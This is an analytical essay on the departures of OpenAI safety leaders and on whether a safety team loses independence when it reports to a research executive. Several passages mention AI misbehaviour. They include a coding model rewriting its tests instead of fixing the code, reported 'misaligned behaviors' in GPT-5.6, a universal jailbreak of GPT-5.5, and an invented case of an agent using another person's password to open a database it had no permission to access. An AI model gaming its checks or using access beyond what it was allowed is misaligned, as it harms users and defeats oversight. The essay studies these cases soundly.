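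In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Because of the exception for these clauses, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) could report only that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Senior people are probably the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause, so the exception may cover some of those whose opinions would be most informative.

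Before 23 May 2024, a former employee's silence was almost no evidence of what they thought. Lilian Weng, Vallone, Aleksander Madry and Joshua Achiam all left later, when the standard papers no longer forbade criticism. Their silence is a little more informative, though confidentiality terms still applied, and anyone who kept OpenAI shares had a financial interest in the company's reputation, particularly as it prepared to go public.

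### The June 2024 letter

Twelve days after OpenAI changed the policy, eleven of its current and former employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn the public about AI. They said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about the risks. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told the New York Times that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing to be the first there".

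Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) supported the whistleblowers' right to speak but found they had told the public very little. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer also complained that whistleblowers' letters rarely connect general alarm to particular products or decisions, or describe what safe development would look like in practice.

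The signatories could say that their contracts forbade them to give details, and Platformer accepted this as a possible explanation. But people who had no details to give could say the same thing. The leaked exit papers support the letter's claim that OpenAI had restricted what its staff could say. There was much less public evidence for the charge of recklessness.

An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees to report concerns. Such a hotline lets employees warn the company, whereas the signatories were asking for the freedom to warn people outside it.

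### Brundage's essay

Brundage resigned in October 2024 and published the fullest explanation of anyone in this history. He gave three reasons in his essay and said it was hard to say which was most important.

Brundage wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. Meyer writes that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on his research, which is harsher than Brundage's own account. Meyer also recalls that Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

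Brundage also left to reduce his bias. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from someone with a financial stake in the industry. He wanted policymakers to act more urgently on AI, and believed that people often dismiss such appeals as hype when they come from an AI company.

Finally, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI still needed to do to be ready for AGI. He also worked on how ready the world was, including how governments should regulate OpenAI, and thought he could do that better from outside the company.

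The essay is best known for the statement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either. Brundage qualified this in the next paragraph. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when it matters, which he said depended on safety culture, regulation, how difficult safety turns out to be, and other factors. He used "ready for AGI" to mean ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, and he disliked that the term AGI suggests a single threshold.

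With the qualification, Brundage's statement is a judgement about the work that remained in 2024, not a prediction that OpenAI will fail. He still considered the gaps large enough to spend the rest of his career on AI policy. The sentence reads like an accusation against his employer when a news story prints it alone, as 金融界 did in its July 2026 list of departed leaders.

Brundage wrote that, in most cases, people should take a job at OpenAI, especially in safety and security, and that everyone there should remember that their words and actions help shape its culture. This is quite different from the view attributed to him in the same list, that staying at OpenAI meant tacitly accepting its values.

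Meyer suggests that Brundage may have left because his job had narrowed over the years, a reason Brundage did not give. Some of his research on near-term policy had passed to Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, executives with more political experience, and he had just lost his economics group to Ronnie Chatterji. Meyer wonders whether losing the group finally led him to leave. Brundage did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The timing is consistent with Meyer's suggestion, but also with Brundage's own account, since a smaller role would make outside work more attractive.

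He left on good terms and planned to start or join a nonprofit working on AI policy. Altman commented on a draft of the essay, and OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or make others doubt it. The open offer and his good relations with the company gave him reasons to be gentle, so the essay may understate his criticisms.

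### Praise, silence and "no particular reason"

In his farewell, Sutskever called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Hetzner (2024) notes that he endorsed Altman, Greg Brockman and Mira Murati by name, along with Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist. Six months earlier, he had voted to fire Altman, though he soon apologised and signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

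Sutskever wrote his farewell before OpenAI released people from the exit agreement. That agreement could have kept him from criticising the company, but nothing in the accounts of it suggests that it required praise, so his endorsement is some evidence of his confidence in OpenAI. In June 2024, however, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose research is entirely about building superintelligence safely. He could have believed that OpenAI would succeed and still wanted a second attempt, but he would have had less reason to start one if his confidence in OpenAI had been complete.

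Weng, who went on to Thinking Machines Lab, also praised OpenAI in her farewell, crediting it with setting a new industry standard for training models to be both capable and responsible. She had worked on this training herself.

Vallone led research on how OpenAI's models should respond in sensitive situations, including conversations with users who were becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT or in a mental health crisis. OpenAI at first announced her departure only internally, and she did not criticise the company in public. Gizmodo reports that she left a year after Brundage, which would be October 2025, while 金融界 says she left at the end of 2025. Both could be right if OpenAI told its staff in October and she stayed until the end of the year. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team and continued working on model behaviour and safety.

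Vallone's move to Anthropic is the only hint of what she thought of OpenAI. She may have believed that Anthropic took the subject more seriously, but she could just as easily have had a better offer or wanted to work with former colleagues who were already there.

Madry left in May 2026. 金融界 reports neither a reason nor a next employer. Of all the departures, his is the weakest evidence about safety at OpenAI, because he had been out of Preparedness for almost two years. If there was a dispute over safety, it was probably about his transfer in 2024.

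Two reports indicate that Achiam announced his resignation on 7 July, California time. *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, says he posted his farewell on 8 July, but the article appeared at 12:35 that day in Beijing, when it was still the evening of 7 July in San Francisco. Gizmodo wrote that he had resigned "four days ago", which also gives 7 July if its article came out on the 11th, the day after Wired's story. His last working day was to be 24 July, so he was still at OpenAI when Heidecke's exit became public.

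Achiam wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving and that no specific event had prompted the timing. He had been thinking about it for a long time, and it now felt right. He added that the whole world knew the "secret" (presumably that very powerful AI is coming) and that it seemed possible to advance the mission outside the frontier labs.

Achiam gave a reason of sorts, and it resembles Brundage's. The rest of his message was hopeful, according to The Paper's *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (2026). He recalled that when he joined as an intern in 2017, computers could neither speak nor think, and he looked forward to a world so prosperous that meeting everyone's basic needs would no longer be a problem. He also warned that humanity's future depended on the choices people make about AGI and superintelligence. He did not say where he was going next.

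In 2018, Achiam told Elon Musk in front of colleagues that racing to AGI would sacrifice safety, and Musk insulted him. His co-workers gave him a golden donkey trophy to commemorate the insult. It was displayed in court two months before he resigned, when he testified for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. His past willingness to argue openly about safety makes it somewhat less likely that he was hiding a serious grievance when he left, though people often behave differently when they can choose a friendly goodbye over a public quarrel.

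Achiam had been chief futurist for less than five months. The job was to study how AI would reshape society and to help institutions prepare. According to 智东西, he called the post novel and experimental in February. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had joined OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures, and the two were to overlap briefly for a handover, so at least some of Achiam's work seems to have continued after he left.

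### Dismissals with a disputed cause

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the dismissal came after she had opposed a plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a summary by the radio station KFGO that does not name her. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

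The order of events doesn't show that her opposition caused the dismissal. OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint unrelated to her opposition, or it may have taken a weak complaint more seriously because it was about her. Only internal records could show which, particularly records of when the colleague complained and how OpenAI treated similar cases.

KFGO's summary also mentions a researcher who quit in the week the story broke, after two years at OpenAI. She wrote in the New York Times that she had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT because it could manipulate users. Both women objected to ways of making money from a product already in wide use, whereas the Superalignment researchers worried mainly about systems that did not exist yet.

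Aschenbrenner, who left Superalignment in April 2024, may belong here too. Gizmodo includes him among those who quit, while Platformer says OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking. On the day of the open letter, he published a 165-page paper on the path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and the difficulty of aligning it. Platformer thought the paper explained the problem better than the letter did.

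A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when three former safety employees published a letter answering allegations about why OpenAI had fired them (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

### What the reasons have in common

Most of these people kept working on the safety of advanced AI, or said they would. Leike, Schulman and Vallone did so at Anthropic, and Sutskever at his own company. Brundage, Campbell and Achiam wanted to pursue OpenAI's stated mission from outside it. They had all stopped believing that OpenAI was the best place for them to do the work, or at least had found somewhere they preferred. None of them said in their statements that the mission was wrong or that the risks had turned out to be small.

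They differ over how much of this was OpenAI's fault. Leike blamed its priorities, and Kokotajlo blamed its leaders. Brundage's main reasons would apply at any large AI company, since they all have some control over what their staff publish and give them a financial interest in the company's success. That makes his essay much weaker evidence against OpenAI in particular than Leike's thread. Campbell falls somewhere between them, because she left over a specific decision by OpenAI but described it with more regret than anger.

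Their choice of employer shows a related disagreement. Leike and Sutskever went on to work at companies that build advanced models, so they evidently thought such a company could do safety research properly. Brundage doubted that anyone employed by one could be a fully credible voice on policy. If he was right, better management at OpenAI might have kept Leike but not Brundage.

None of the leaders who left mentioned a reporting line in their public explanations. They complained about resources, trust, publication and the loss of a team, which a change of manager may or may not affect. Leike's complaint about compute is the most closely related to reporting lines, because a research executive had turned down his team's requests.

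## Do the departures form a pattern, or are they ordinary turnover?

The 2024 exits look like a pattern. Nearly half of a small group of researchers left within months, and several gave related reasons. The 2026 exits are much harder to distinguish from turnover across the company. Published counts don't help much, because they list who left but not how many people could have left.

### Why the counts differ

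Business Insider's July 2026 list has eight people, including Lilian Weng, Jan Leike, Miles Brundage, Andrea Vallone, Aleksander Madry and Johannes Heidecke. Gizmodo's timeline also has eight entries, but only five are departures: Leike, Brundage, Vallone, Joshua Achiam and Heidecke. The other three are the closures of Superalignment and Mission Alignment, and Achiam's new title of chief futurist.

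The Next Web's July article mentioned five safety departures, including those of Ilya Sutskever and Weng, whom Gizmodo left out, but not Vallone's. It mentioned Achiam only for his change of title, although he had resigned a few days earlier. The same passage listed the exits of OpenAI's product chief, the head of Sora and a technology chief for business products, none of whom ran a safety team.

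Journalists also use "head of safety" loosely. The day before Wired's story on Heidecke, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that a top safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July. That was Achiam's last day, so anyone reading only the headlines could have thought both stories were about the same person. In August, Axios also reported the departures of Sandhini Agarwal and of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year.

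Other lists cover more junior staff or people who had not left. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* repeats Vox's May 2024 count, which includes two researchers OpenAI reportedly dismissed, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) covers Madry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had then only changed jobs inside OpenAI.

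A fairer method is to choose a group first and then see who stays. Obsolete's reporting allows one such test. In May 2024 OpenAI put five senior staff on its new Safety and Security Committee alongside board members. The five were Madry, Weng, John Schulman, security chief Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Eleven months later, only Knight and Pachocki had the same or similar roles. The three who had gone were the ones who led safety or alignment work. The sample is tiny, but OpenAI picked the group before anyone knew who would leave.

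### How long the two senior posts lasted

Another way to avoid cherry-picking is to measure how long each person held the two senior posts, head of Safety Systems and head of Preparedness. The calculation below leaves out Saachi Jain, who became interim head of Safety Systems only in July 2026.

| Post | Holder | From | To | Months | Range the dates allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Weng | July 2023 at the earliest | November 2024 | 16 | 16 or fewer |
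| Safety Systems | Heidecke | November 2024 | July 2026 | 20 | 19 to 31 |
| Preparedness | Madry | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 | 7 to 9 |
| Preparedness | Candela | July 2024 | March 2025 | 8 | 8 or 9 |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 | July 2026 | 6 | 5 or 6 |

In order, the five tenures are 6, 8, 9, 16 and 20 months, so the median is 9 months.

Weng's starting date is the least certain. OpenAI formed Safety Systems around the time Dave Willner stepped down in July 2023, so she probably led it for 16 months at most. PYMNTS, following Wired, reports that Heidecke took over when she left the company. But her last title was vice president of research and safety, so she may have handed him the post earlier in 2024. If he held it for two years, as The Next Web wrote, his tenure rises to 24 months and hers falls to 12 at most.

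The Preparedness dates are firmer. OpenAI introduced Madry as head in October 2023, though Obsolete puts the team's start in that December. Candela wrote in mid-April 2025 that he had changed jobs three weeks earlier. For Scandinaro, only the months are known. Any combination of dates within these limits gives a median between seven and nine months.

The two posts differ greatly, which the combined median doesn't show. No head of Preparedness lasted a year in the post, and the team had no single head for about ten months between Candela and Scandinaro. Yet all three heads stayed at OpenAI when they gave up the post. The company reassigned two of them, and Candela described his move as his own choice. Preparedness therefore had the less stable leadership, but most of that instability wouldn't appear in a list of exits.

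Such changes can do damage even when each has an innocent reason. A former employee told Obsolete that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", which made it hard even for staff to learn what the company had promised, whether it had kept its word and who was responsible. A new head every eight months would make all this even harder to track.

### Thirty researchers, then sixteen

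The best-known figure on the wider staff is Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 of them were left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By AGI safety he meant research on keeping future, much more powerful systems from causing catastrophe.

Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he was partly counting from outside, though he still had friends doing this work at OpenAI. Goldman does not report a method or a full list of the 30, but the published names allow a rough check. Goldman names ten people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Kokotajlo and four more from Vox's list (Cullen O'Keefe, William Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov) bring the total to 15. His estimate implies 14, but he may have defined the group a little differently. The number of departures therefore looks about right, but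 the starting figure of 30 depends on his word.

His estimate leaves out everyone who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. It also leaves out new hires, because it follows one group of people over time. Sixteen members of that group remained, but that is not the total number of people doing AGI safety research that August. Some of the 16 had moved to other teams, where Kokotajlo said they could work on similar projects.

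The figure has also grown in retelling. Fourteen out of 30 is 47%, which Goldman's headline correctly describes as "nearly half". *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post from October 2024, changed this to "more than half".

According to the same post, OpenAI grew from 770 employees to 1,700 in about a year. With no new hires in AGI safety, the group would have fallen from 3.9% of staff (30 of 770) to 0.9% (16 of 1,700). Company growth alone would have cut its share to 1.8%, and the departures would have roughly halved that. OpenAI probably hired some AGI safety researchers during the year, so the true fall was probably smaller.

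Nobody seems to have published a later estimate on the same basis, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI rebuilt the group after 2024 or let it shrink further.

### Executives outside safety

OpenAI has lost many other senior people. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported in April 2026 that only two of its 11 cofounders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, remained at OpenAI, and that at least 12 senior executives had left in 2025. Business Insider counted 12 executive exits in 2026 by August. The head of data centres left at the start of September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

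Some of these executives stayed no longer than the heads of Preparedness. Denise Dresser left within a year of becoming chief revenue officer, and Barret Zoph's second spell at the company lasted five months. Fortune's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026) followed four women who joined in senior business roles and found that after about two years only Sarah Friar, the finance chief, still had her original job. Two of the others had left their roles for health reasons. Fortune wrote about these four because most had left, so they aren't a fair sample for estimating turnover. Brad Lightcap, by contrast, was chief operating officer for about four years (Forlini, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, 2026).

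It is hard to show that safety leaders left at an unusual rate in 2026. The 2024 losses stand out more, because losing 14 of 30 specialists in well under a year would be a lot almost anywhere. Without a company-wide departure rate, though, nobody can say how unusual that was for OpenAI.

### Exits at other labs

Safety leaders also leave OpenAI's competitors. Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) grouped him with two cofounders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who quit within 24 hours of each other that week. The article presented these exits as warnings about safety and commercial pressure,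 but reported nothing the two cofounders had said about either.

One resignation cannot establish a turnover rate for Anthropic, and a fair comparison would need the number of safety leaders at each lab. Movement between the labs is somewhat more informative. Leike, Schulman and Vallone went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Chang noted that several other former OpenAI staff had done the same. Scandinaro is the only safety leader known to have moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. This suggests that Anthropic was more attractive to safety leaders, whether because of its approach to safety, its pay or the former colleagues already there. Schulman soon left Anthropic, joining Mira Murati's start-up in February 2025.

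### Four explanations

If people left because they had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, safety staff should have left at a higher rate than their colleagues and soon after events that damaged that trust. Some should have given something up to leave. The 2024 exits fit this well. All seven people in Vox's count left in the months after the board tried to fire Altman, and Kokotajlo gave up his equity. He told Goldman that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal", though his doubts had begun earlier. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

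If competition for talent explained the departures, strong researchers of every kind would leave, and they would move in several directions. Schulman's two moves fit this explanation, as do Zoph's departure for Murati's company and his return to OpenAI. Competition is a poor explanation for the departures of Brundage and Rosie Campbell, who left without naming a new employer.

A fast-growing company divides old jobs and creates new ones, so its managers change posts often. It also has few long-serving staff. David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Both mass departures and rapid growth produce that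 result. When a company goes from 770 people to 1,700 in a year, more than half of its staff have been there for less than a year even if nobody leaves. Growth may also explain some of the reshuffling at Preparedness, but it doesn't explain why experienced people leave. It should also have brought in new safety researchers, which a later headcount could confirm.

Restructuring before the stock market listing would produce a cluster of exits in 2026, across many departments and often at the company's initiative. Axios attributed the summer's changes more to strategy than to general turnover in AI. According to TechRadar, OpenAI had essentially split the data centre chief's job among three executives before he left. It had done much the same with Scandinaro's, which suggests it was not singling out safety when it broke up his post.

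Money may also have played a part. Two former employees told Forlini that many people had made around $10 million when OpenAI bought back employees' shares. Such a payout makes it easier for anyone to leave, whatever their job. Dresser's exit fits this explanation less well, because she may have forfeited substantial compensation by leaving so soon, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026). The IPO came too late to explain the 2024 exits.

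These causes can combine. Someone who has lost trust in a company may stay until a competitor makes an offer or the shares pay out.

### Is an exit itself evidence?

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that some exits are evidence even without an explanation. Salib, a law professor, wrote the article for the legal and national security site Lawfare a week after Leike resigned. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a top researcher who was seriously worried about AI, because it had the best models to study, great resources, and a position from which to raise the alarm. He concluded that such a researcher would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work.

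Salib also considered that the researchers might not have believed their own warnings, or that OpenAI might have discovered that the danger was solved or imaginary, leaving their team with nothing to do. He found this implausible because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable. He allowed for honest disagreement inside the company about the risk, but thought it would still be irresponsible to close the team ten months after founding it. He concluded that either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously or the people who left were delusional.

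The argument's weak point is its claim that OpenAI was the best place to work. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever started his own company, so neither gave up safety work or the chance to work on powerful models. They only needed to think they could do better elsewhere. Brundage thought he could do policy work better outside any AI company, so he had a reason to leave even a very careful one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worried researcher has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year if the company takes safety seriously and a 40% chance if it doesn't. After one exit, an observer who had thought the two cases equally likely should put the chance that the company doesn't take safety seriously at 67%. If a good competitor raises both chances of leaving by 20 points, to 40% and 60%, that estimate should be only 60%.

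People who stay are also evidence. With the original numbers, a researcher who stays for the year should lower the observer's estimate from 50% to 43%. Salib counted the departures but not the colleagues who remained, who by Kokotajlo's estimate made up slightly more than half of the group. The 14 exits also aren't all independent evidence, since some people probably left because their managers had gone or their team had closed.

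Salib's reasoning should also apply to other labs and to people who join them. Sharma's resignation would then count against Anthropic, and Scandinaro's move from Anthropic would count in OpenAI's favour. Few people would draw a strong conclusion from either.

Exits are much better evidence when the person gives a reason that others can check. Leike said his team was struggling for compute, and half a dozen people familiar with the team later described how its requests were refused. These accounts support Salib's view of OpenAI's priorities in 2024 far better than Leike's resignation alone does. Heidecke gave no such reason, and he left in a summer when executives from many departments were leaving, so his exit is very weak evidence. Even Leike's account is evidence only about what managers were willing to fund, not about whether a particular model was safe to release, which depends on how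 the model behaved in tests and in use.

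## Does safety lose independence when it reports to a research executive?

A safety team probably loses independence when it reports to a research executive, although it may gain influence in return. Independence here means the team's ability to get information, reach findings and escalate them without the consent of those whose work it judges. It differs from authority, which is the formal power to stop a release, and from influence, which is how often the team's advice changes what the company does. An outside auditor, for example, can be completely independent but have no authority.

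In the July argument over the reorganisation, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, promised safety staff more influence, while critics worried mostly about their independence. Both could be right. A safety researcher who helps plan a training run can change it in ways an outside examiner can't, but may later find it harder to report that the resulting model is unfit to release.

### The case for merging

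Chen's best argument is that many of a model's faults begin in training and are easiest to fix there. For example, a coding model may learn to rewrite its tests instead of repairing the program. A safety researcher who reads the grading code before the training run might prevent this in an afternoon. After the run, the company has to retrain the model or build filters around it. More frequent launches also leave less time to examine a finished model, so more depends on what happened earlier.

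But early access doesn't require a shared boss. A company could give a separate safety team the right to read training plans and test unfinished versions. Chen could answer that this right is less useful than being in the meetings, since busy researchers tend to help their own manager's staff first. That is plausible, but the published passages of his memo, which mention "coordination challenges", give no example of safety staff getting access too late.

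OpenAI's spokesperson argued that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do. This matters a great deal in testing for dangerous abilities. A model that fails to break into a test network may be unable to do so, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools and instructions. The people who trained it are the most likely to know how to get the best performance from it. A safety team cut off from them could approve a model without finding abilities that a determined outsider would find. But the same argument would equally support putting research under a safety executive.

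A separate team can also become unpopular. Two weeks after the leaders of Superalignment quit in 2024, Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that several AI safety experts said OpenAI may have erred by separating the team from the rest of research, partly because that can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who see safety staff as police will probably tell them less.

Superalignment is a poor test of this because it had its own leaders and agenda but depended on research managers to approve its requests for extra compute. Its troubles are much stronger evidence against isolating a safety team than against giving one its own budget and a strong leader.

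Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, since the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Sam Altman. Two years later, the complaint was that safety had moved further from release decisions. The two complaints are compatible, because reporting to the chief executive gives a safety team access to power but still leaves it under someone who wants to launch.

In its August article on how OpenAI had divided its work on catastrophic risk by subject, TNW added that a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. TNW says plenty of security organisations have moved such analysis next to the engineers and called it an improvement, but it names none of them. Filed warnings do at least leave a record of who gave them. TNW also gave the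 best reply to its argument, which is that regulators, reporters and the company's own staff can later hold a named team to its judgement.

### The case against, and who made it

The Next Web attributed the criticism of the July merger only to "critics". The newsletter aidatumpoint made it in its own name, but argued it weakly. It interpreted Chen's memo as citing speed as both the source of the problem and the reason safety cannot slow anything down. Chen did write that faster training had made coordination harder, but not that safety staff were barred from delaying a launch.

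The newsletter's further claim that the merger was OpenAI's response to problems with GPT-5.6 is unlikely, given the dates. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, had publicly said the model could show "concerning forms of misaligned behaviors" when writing code on its own. But OpenAI had launched it only that week, according to *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), the Wired article that broke the story, and companies seldom plan a reorganisation in a few days. The article also describes an attempt to "further integrate" the two groups, which suggests that the process had already begun.

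GPT-5.6 is better evidence about independence. A current member of the safety staff publicly described a fault in the new product, and OpenAI disclosed it too. Safety had probably been reporting to Chen for more than three months by then, so having a research executive at the top of the chain did not keep the finding secret. But OpenAI released the model anyway, and disclosing a fault is easier than delaying a launch because of it.

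The argument is better than the newsletter's version of it. An executive responsible for both a model's progress and the judgment of its safety has to weigh her own launch date against her own staff's warning. This can distort the result even if she is honest, because most safety findings are ambiguous and someone with a deadline will tend to find the reassuring interpretation more convincing. A separate safety head has no launch date to protect when defending the warning.

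A defender of the merger can reply that every company has an executive who answers for both progress and safety. At OpenAI, Altman did so when Johannes Heidecke reported to him, and he still does. On this view, the July merger moved an existing conflict of interest down the hierarchy.

That is true, but the reporting level still matters because it determines who hears about a disagreement. When the heads of research and safety disagree in front of the chief executive, he hears both arguments, and the board can later ask why he chose one of them. A single vice president could settle the same disagreement inside her own department without anyone above her learning of it.

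Other commentators said little about structure. Andrew Curran's joke about a curse, which 金融界 repeated, was about turnover. Gizmodo suggested, generously, that a safety test that is sensible today may be an unnecessary bottleneck tomorrow. It also suggested, without direct evidence, that such talk is an excuse for shipping faster. Checking whether the tests OpenAI drops were still finding faults would help show which reading is right.

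According to TNW, the Financial Times reported in August that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. Any structure that kept changing could frustrate employees.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, argued in The Atlantic that the company moves too quickly from one launch to the next to leave enough room for care. He blames the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, a separate safety head would face much the same pressure as Mia Glaese does now. But a reporting line affects whom managers promote and whose objections they listen to, and culture partly depends on both.

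### What a manager controls

An executive who runs both research and safety can more easily get information to the safety team. She can tell researchers to share their plans, and she hears about changes in training without asking. A separate head of safety has to rely on requests, formal rights and goodwill.

If the executive who approves what safety staff write also wants the launch to go well, she has a reason to prefer mild wording. The "chilling effect" that Daniel Kokotajlo described came well before the merger, so a company can discourage candour under either structure. Still, a separate safety head would have less reason to soften a report about somebody else's model. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, launched in April 2026, invites outside researchers to do independent work at the lab, but The Next Web describes no role for them in launch decisions.

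A separate head of safety is better placed to secure computing power only if the company gives her a protected budget. Safety tests of a large model use the same chips as research, and if she has to ask the research chief for them every time, she has little independence in practice. Superalignment, for example, had its requests for compute refused. A joint executive can quickly move chips to safety or away from it, so the merger makes safety's share of compute depend more on one person's priorities.

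Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, said during Elon Musk's legal battle with Altman that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*). His count included people who train models as well as people who test them, so an executive in charge of both research and safety could move staff from testing to training without changing the total.

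A separate reporting line helps most with pay and promotion, because a separate head of safety can reward evaluators for finding faults. An evaluator who expects her next promotion to depend on a research executive has a reason to avoid becoming known for causing delays. She may not notice the effect, since it works through small choices such as whether to run one more test or how to word a summary.

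Separating safety from research still doesn't make safety staff fully independent, because those with OpenAI shares gain if the company does well, whoever their manager is. This was part of Miles Brundage's case for leaving. An executive who runs both research and safety can also promote researchers for making their own models safer, which a separate safety head can't do. If she does, the safety staff will have fewer faults to find.

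Separation also makes it easier to escalate disagreements. In 2025 Heidecke could take one straight to Altman. Saachi Jain, the current head of Safety Systems, reports to Altman through Glaese and Chen. She can presumably still write to him, and OpenAI has formal review bodies outside the management chain. But going over two managers' heads uses up goodwill, so a sensible person saves it for the clearest cases and leaves ambiguous ones with those managers.

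### An invented case: a fault two weeks before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a coding agent in 14 days. An evaluator runs 200 trials in which the agent lacks permission to open a database. In three trials, the agent searches the user's files for somebody else's password and uses it.

Three in 200 is 1.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. One reader might see an agent that will break into systems every day once it has enough users, while another might see a quirk of an artificial test. A full round of retraining and retesting would delay the launch by three weeks. Engineers could instead build a filter that blocks password files in ten days, but they would have little time left to test it.

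In the first case, the evaluator tells the separate safety head on day 1. She wants another 800 trials, which require chips from the research department and help from people busy with the launch. She gets the chips on day 4 and the results on day 6. The agent stole passwords in 12 of the new trials, again 1.5%, which narrows the plausible range to between 0.8% and 2.6%. Nobody has found the cause yet.

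On day 7 she sends the chief executive a written recommendation to delay. The research chief sends him a note in favour of the filter. The chief executive may well side with research. If he does, he will have read both arguments and overruled a named executive, and he will have to explain that decision if the agent later breaks into a customer's database.

Now suppose one vice president runs both research and safety. The head of safety tells her on day 1, and she finds the chips that evening. She also asks the researcher who built the training tasks to look for a cause. By day 3 they have the same results from 800 trials and have found a likely cause, a task that gave the model credit for reaching a database by any means. The team removes the task and repeats only the last stage of training. If that works, the company launches a better model on time. The separate safety head, who still had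 no cause on day 7, would have had little chance of doing that.

But suppose it fails, and on day 12 the agent is still stealing passwords. The vice president has promised her boss the date, and her researchers have lost most of two weeks to the repair. Her engineers have built the filter as a backup, and it will probably work. She chooses the filter over the delay that her head of safety wanted, and tells the research chief that the team found and mitigated a problem. The chief executive gets one accurate line about a mitigated problem and doesn't learn that his head of safety disagreed.

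In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Finding it took six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing campaigns confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out. The fix may have been excellent, but when outsiders can't check a late repair, it matters more whether the insiders who check it are free to say it failed.

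A separate safety group doesn't guarantee enough time either. In 2024, an anonymous OpenAI employee told The Washington Post, in a passage quoted by The Verge, that colleagues had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process." Safety Systems was then a separate group under Lilian Weng.

### Early faults and late ones

In the hypothetical case, the joint structure did better when the team could fix the fault before the launch date, but the separate structure did better once someone had to ask for a delay. So the choice depends partly on how many faults a company finds early enough to fix.

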